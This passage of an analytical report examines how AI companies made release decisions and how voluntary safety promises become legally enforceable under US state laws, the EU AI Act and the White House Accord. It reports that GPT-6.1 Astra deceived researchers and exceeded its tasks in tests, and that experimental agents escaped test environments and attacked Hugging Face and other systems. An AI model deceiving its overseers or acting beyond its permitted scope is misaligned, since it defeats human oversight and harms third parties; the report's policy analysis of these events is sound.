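According to Horwitz, Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play after Reuters asked about them. Markey wrote that the company did not revise the rules until Reuters made them public. In both accounts, Meta changed the rules only after outside scrutiny. Meta didn't comment on a separate rule that allowed statements demeaning people because of characteristics such as race.

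That rule also puzzled Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), she distinguished between a platform hosting a user's troubling post and a company producing such material itself. Meta had spent years deciding which posts to leave up, and its staff may have applied the same tolerance to chatbots without noticing that the company was now the speaker, although no public evidence confirms this.

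### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let deception block a launch, and that promise applied to a model it was preparing in the autumn of 2026. Gangwar (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at working without human help, but in internal tests it didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

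OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The New York Times also reported that the model had missed the company's safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jain's explanation doesn't establish whether safety staff made the decision themselves or had to persuade executives.

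The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can count the harm that OpenAI avoided. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra and waited a matter of weeks for the next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November.

This case is the best evidence of the four that a voluntary promise changed a product. OpenAI had named deception as a reason to block a launch, and it blocked this one after testers found deception. But it might have done so without the promise, because a model that ignores instructions and goes beyond its task is a worse product, particularly for a business that wants to leave it working alone. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, made it more popular in trials.

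Shelving the model was also easier than it might have been. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. It already faced lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, and a day after confirming the decision it signed the White House Accord. A badly behaved new model would have been unwelcome for all these reasons. The restraint is just as useful to the public, but these circumstances make it harder to predict what OpenAI would do with a deceptive model that customers loved.

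### Anthropic's delayed training run, November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training the next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. No published rule required Anthropic to delay its next model, since earlier in the year it had dropped its pledge to pause training. Anthropic set the new standard and judged that it fell short at about the same time.

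Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He would extend it if progress was inadequate by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

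The company did have outside evidence that its work was speeding up. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had examined its internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In September, Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

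Delaying pretraining had no immediate effect on users, because the model didn't exist. Two other steps were closer to a release decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused model launches and would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

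The delay probably gained very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projects that the six-week delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic didn't stop its research, so its staff could keep finding improvements to use when the training run began.

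The forecasters expect more from the 14-day wait, provided that Anthropic maintains it through a period of very rapid progress. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effects could add up because the wait would apply to each new model. These projections are uncertain, and the group that made them wants AI research paused as soon as possible, but it did not dismiss everything Anthropic offered. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) was harsher. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thought Anthropic was now offering to slow down to 85.

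Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters may both be right, since a delay can erase a good part of one company's lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

Commercial timing is harder to rule out. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a public offering that raised $81 billion. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, and the share price rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors evidently didn't punish the company. The announcement came too late to raise the price of the original offering, which counts against the most cynical explanation.

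*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also had a political purpose. In it, Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that the company believes in the rules he wants Congress to pass, including compulsory testing and limits on the pace of development. This looks more like an attempt to shape a law than to prevent one. Lotz notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Recruitment matters to Amodei too. When new employees say a responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down.

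One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company was using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, somebody would probably blow the whistle. An outside evaluator could answer the question if Anthropic shared its training schedule from before the decision.

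### What weakens a review

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to explain why an ethics review can exist and still have little influence. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression" and describes five ways it can happen:

- Reviewers can't escalate a concern to anyone who will delay or change the product.
- Short deadlines leave too little time for a proper review.
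- The company puts speed and market position ahead of the reviewers' concerns.
- Responsibility is so divided between departments that nobody clearly owns the decision.
- The company's ethics work is prominent in public but has no authority inside.

Under ethics suppression, the company's commitment may be sincere and its reviewers may do good work, but their findings don't affect the decision. Ethics washing, by contrast, is about keeping up appearances. An investigator would look for washing by comparing the company's claims with its conduct, but would need to compare the reviewers' recommendations with what the company then did to detect suppression.

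The GPT-4o update fits Frimpong's account best. Testers noticed a real problem, and the company launched anyway because of favourable user data. Responsibility was also divided. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. There is no clear sign that a short deadline was to blame, and more time might not have helped, because the testers had already noticed the problem. They needed more authority, or at least a rule requiring someone to resolve their doubts before the launch.

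Meta's standards fit less well. No public evidence shows that a reviewer objected and was overruled, and the people who might have objected approved the document. Frimpong uses a separate term, "governance failure", for checks that are ineffective or badly designed, which seems to describe this case better. Giving those reviewers more power could have made the harmful rules harder to remove. "Ethics washing" isn't quite right either, because an internal document can't impress the public. However, critics of ethics washing do look for gaps like the one between this document and Meta's official policies.

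OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it was nearly finished, despite heavy competitive pressure, which goes against the general pattern Frimpong finds. The decision is still consistent with the theory, because Frimpong allows that some organisations keep strong oversight under pressure and that reviewers' influence rises and falls. OpenAI's record illustrates these shifts. In April 2025 the company went ahead with a launch despite testers' doubts, then promised to give such doubts more weight. "Code Orange" followed in October, and a year later poor test results stopped a launch.

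Anthropic was not one of Frimpong's four companies. Its delay also counts against the idea that competition leads companies to set safety aside. But the chief executive announced the delay, so it offers little evidence about whether reviewers below him could stop a product he wanted to release.

One researcher did all the coding for Frimpong's study, using only public documents and press reports. The companies were deliberately chosen because they had documented controversies, so we can't infer from them how common ethics suppression is. Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft, but still treats the company as showing that mature procedures don't remove the risk. That may be correct, but if both conflict and its absence count in favour of the theory, it becomes difficult to test. A useful test would specify in advance what a healthy review looks like.

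### Why the public heard about these cases

These four decisions are not a fair sample of release decisions. Users complained loudly about GPT-4o, and a journalist got hold of Meta's standards. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the decision reflected fairly well on the company once it had confirmed the story. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself, in an essay arguing for his preferred laws. The public is much less likely to hear about a release that went ahead over an objection and caused no obvious harm, or about a quiet two-week delay that fixed a fault.

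This can make news coverage badly misleading. Suppose that, out of 1,000 launches, companies wrongly overrule their reviewers 20 times and delay a product for safety 80 times. If the public hears about half of the bad decisions and one in 20 of the delays, it will know of ten bad decisions and four delays, although delays were four times as common. The bias can also favour companies, since those that publicise every delay and hide most of their mistakes would look far too good.

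Four cases are too few to give a rate, since Microsoft alone carries out more than 2,000 reviews a year. Two examples of restraint also don't show that a company will restrain itself when it has more to lose. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

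OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is valuable because it describes what the company knew before the launch as well as what went wrong afterwards. Similar accounts of a random sample of launches, including ones that drew no complaints, would be even more valuable.

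## How voluntary promises become enforceable

A company usually faces no penalty merely for breaking a voluntary promise. But the promise can become enforceable if it misleads customers, if the company writes it into a contract, if a statute obliges the company to keep it, or if a regulator accepts it as a way of complying with a law. Most of the AI cases described here began in 2026, so their claims are still allegations.

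### False claims about safety

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Most states have similar laws. The claim must be definite enough to be false, such as "we test every model before release." A vague statement like "we care about safety" is almost impossible to disprove.

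The Commission applied this test to a fairness claim in December 2024. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, had advertised its product as free of racial and gender bias, and the Commission alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence. IntelliVision settled and may no longer make such claims without reliable testing to support them.

State attorneys general have since brought much larger cases against OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026. The Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate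 safety testing, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that the states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. California and Oregon sued in November, bringing the total to 11 states. Tech Policy Press also counted more than a dozen private suits.

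OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders. The allegations may all predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. A later improvement can't make an earlier claim true, but it could affect what a court orders now. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

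California's case against OpenAI depends most directly on voluntary promises. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If that is true, it is an example of decoupling that could bring legal penalties.

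The state is also suing for public nuisance, a claim that concerns the danger to the public and doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. The state could therefore win part of the case without proving that any safety assurance was false. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### Promises in contracts

A promise in a contract binds the company that made it. A customer who sues has to show that the promise was part of the agreement, that the company broke it and, to recover damages, that the breach caused a loss. Principles on a company's website are seldom part of what a customer agreed to, and a chatbot's terms of use may disclaim most guarantees.

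Business customers can get stronger promises in their contracts. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot products, and to pay any damages if they lost. The promise applied only if customers had used the products' built-in filters, which gave both sides a reason to keep the filters on. It protected customers from lawsuits more than it protected the public from harm.

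Governments can obtain binding promises by settling a case. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement of claims from nearly every state. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Meta may have been sincere, but it also had a commercial reason to want its rivals to take on the same expense.

The main weakness of contracts is that outsiders usually can't enforce them. If a company sells a school a homework chatbot and promises in the contract that no more than 0.5% of conversations will contain a harmful answer, the school can sue when the rate turns out to be 2%. A child who received a harmful answer might have to rely on another law.

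### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires large developers of frontier models, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. An analysis for the California Legislature says each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

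The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A case about breaking the framework, unlike a consumer protection case, doesn't require proof that anyone was likely to be misled.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the Act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. One remaining difference that may matter a good deal is that New York's financial regulator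 can write detailed rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator could therefore make vague duties more exact without a new statute. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The likely reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state. A late amendment limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, and in the final text a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An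 attack on a company's computers doesn't meet that condition. The front page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build weapons or humans losing control of it, and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners.

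Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while others must show this another way. Most leading American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework, follows it, and goes ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, so to fine a company, the European Commission has to show that the company broke the Act, intentionally or through negligence.

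The duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies by early December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

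*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission could reply that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the EU law will have much the same gap as California's.

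### One sentence under two laws

When OpenAI announced its updated Preparedness Framework, it wrote that before it releases a system with High capability, the system "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the danger of severe harm. Suppose a state believes OpenAI has released such a system without good enough safeguards.

Under deception law, the state would first have to show that reasonable customers would read the sentence as a factual claim about how OpenAI releases its models. That should be fairly easy, because the sentence contains the word "must". The state would then have to show that the claim was misleading. OpenAI could reply that it judged the safeguards sufficient, and that experts disagree about such judgments. The most damaging evidence would be an internal record showing that OpenAI's own reviewers called the safeguards inadequate before executives approved the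 release. Finally, the state would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Few casual ChatGPT users have read the Preparedness Framework, but a hospital or bank choosing a supplier may well have.

Under SB 53, California would have to show that the sentence, or an equivalent one, belongs to the framework that OpenAI published under the Act, but not that it mattered to any customer. OpenAI could dispute that the sentence belongs to that framework, since it wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. California would then have to prove that OpenAI didn't comply, and the word "sufficiently" would again make this difficult. If the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI's leadership, and the leadership made it in the prescribed way, even a poor decision may count as compliance. California would have a much easier case if OpenAI had skipped a test or review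 that the framework requires.

| What the state must prove | Deception law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the promise appeared | In a statement to the public | In the framework published under the Act |
| What went wrong | The statement was likely to mislead | The developer didn't follow the framework |
| Effect on customers | The claim mattered to their decisions | None |
| Hardest point for this sentence | Showing that "sufficiently" was false | Showing that a judgement left to the company broke the rule |

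Both laws are therefore better at enforcing procedures than at enforcing a particular level of safety. The invented company's 0.5% ceiling would be far easier to enforce, because a court could compare it with a measured rate.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a one-page document, not a contract or a statute. According to Basu, its "four layers of controls and auditing" include checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight.

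In December the six signatories agreed on dates. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives these:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

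The Accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since it is possible to check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. The dates don't settle what the auditor may see, whether the public will read the results, or what happens after a bad report. The Accord has no penalty of its own, but deception law could still apply. For example, a state could sue a signatory that told customers an external auditor was monitoring its models when it hadn't hired one.

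The Accord may also gain legal force in other ways. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

### Did the promises prevent, shape or prepare for law?

Voluntary promises did not prevent AI laws in general. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first White House commitments, and three American states later passed frontier AI laws.

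The US federal government offers the best evidence that voluntary commitments can prevent regulation. When the Biden administration announced the 2023 commitments, it said it would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA, but Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier models. At the signing of the 2026 Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu describes the pact as making self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. This looks like companies forestalling regulation by persuading officials rather than voters.

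But the same administration opposed much AI regulation well before the Accord. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Accord may have given the administration a reason to do what it already preferred, and companies can't prevent a law that nobody in power intends to pass. Showing that their promises made the difference would require evidence such as a legislator who dropped a bill because of them, and no such evidence has come to light.

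The evidence that promises shaped the law is much stronger. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how Wiener rebuilt a narrower bill, SB 53, around disclosure in July 2025, following the advice of experts Newsom had convened. By then Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for almost two years, and sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to publish their own. SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory but let companies keep choosing their own thresholds. New York moved towards the same design.

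*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that an early law may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. It therefore recommends letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving government the power to check it. One of the paper's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The approach is reasonable as a first step, provided that government can actually check the evidence. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that SB 53 gave the state too little power to learn about incidents. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

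Promises also helped companies prepare, though only partly. OpenAI already had a framework, a review group and a set of tests when it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU. But the incidents of July 2026 happened at companies that had some of the most detailed frameworks in the industry and had prepared their test environments less well than their documents.

### Lobbying and principles

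Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for models used inside a company with confidential summaries for the state.

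These changes fit badly with the principles of transparency and accountability that most AI companies publish. But they don't show that any particular company was hypocritical, because companies lobbied for different things. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. In Europe, TIME reported in 2023, OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. A company can favour regulation and still object to a poorly drafted bill. Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act, wrote that its original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That objection could justify clearer wording, but it doesn't explain cutting a penalty by 90%.

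In the EU, legislators set the duties first, and companies then helped work out the details through a code of practice. In the United States, companies wrote the frameworks first, and states then made them compulsory. The penalties also differ greatly between the EU and the US states.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
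| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Financial regulator and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. California would have to prove 600 separate violations of SB 53 to reach that sum. General consumer law may pose a greater financial risk than either. Oregon alone is seeking $2.035 billion from OpenAI, partly for "lying to parents about safety", according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). A court may award far less, but an American developer could still risk more by misleading parents than by breaking its own framework.

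### Promising less

If a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, a careful lawyer will advise the company to promise less. The company behind the homework chatbot may have to defend its 0.5% ceiling in court if it publishes it, even though its tests left the true failure rate uncertain. It could instead publish a ceiling of 1%, or write only that it "works hard to keep children safe", which is too vague to be false. The phrase "will aim to have" in the Accord's timetable is also hard to prove false.

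It is hard to tell how often this happens. Several companies weakened their promises to pause between 2024 and 2026, while these laws were being debated or taking effect. But Anthropic did not cite legal risk as a reason for its change, and OpenAI made its change before SB 53 passed.

A modest promise that a company keeps is arguably worth more than an ambitious one it doesn't. A parent learns more from an accurate ceiling of 1% than from a ceiling of 0.5% that nobody checks. SB 53's exception for good-faith statements also protects a company that makes a reasonable mistake.

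A statute can take away a company's option of saying nothing. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework. But the law dictates the topics, not how strict the company must be, so a developer can still cover every topic in cautious language. A legislature that wanted a particular level of safety would have to set it or have a regulator do so.

### Agreeing to slow down

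Companies that restrain themselves together may break competition law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. On this view, a joint slowdown gives customers worse products, just as a joint limit on oil production raises petrol prices for drivers.

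The subscribers have to prove that the companies agreed. Similar public statements by several chief executives are not enough by themselves, since each may have reached the same opinion separately or hoped that the others would follow. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its own training run is also lawful if the company made it alone. Even when companies agree on a common testing standard, American courts usually weigh its benefits against its effects on competition.

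An agreement to delay products is legally riskier than a shared test because it directly limits what customers can buy, and good intentions may not make it lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition is dangerous. An AI company that defended a joint pause by blaming the race between companies would make a similar argument.

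Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test methods or incident reports. A statute that imposed the same delay on all companies would be legally safer than a joint delay, because no company would need its rivals' agreement.
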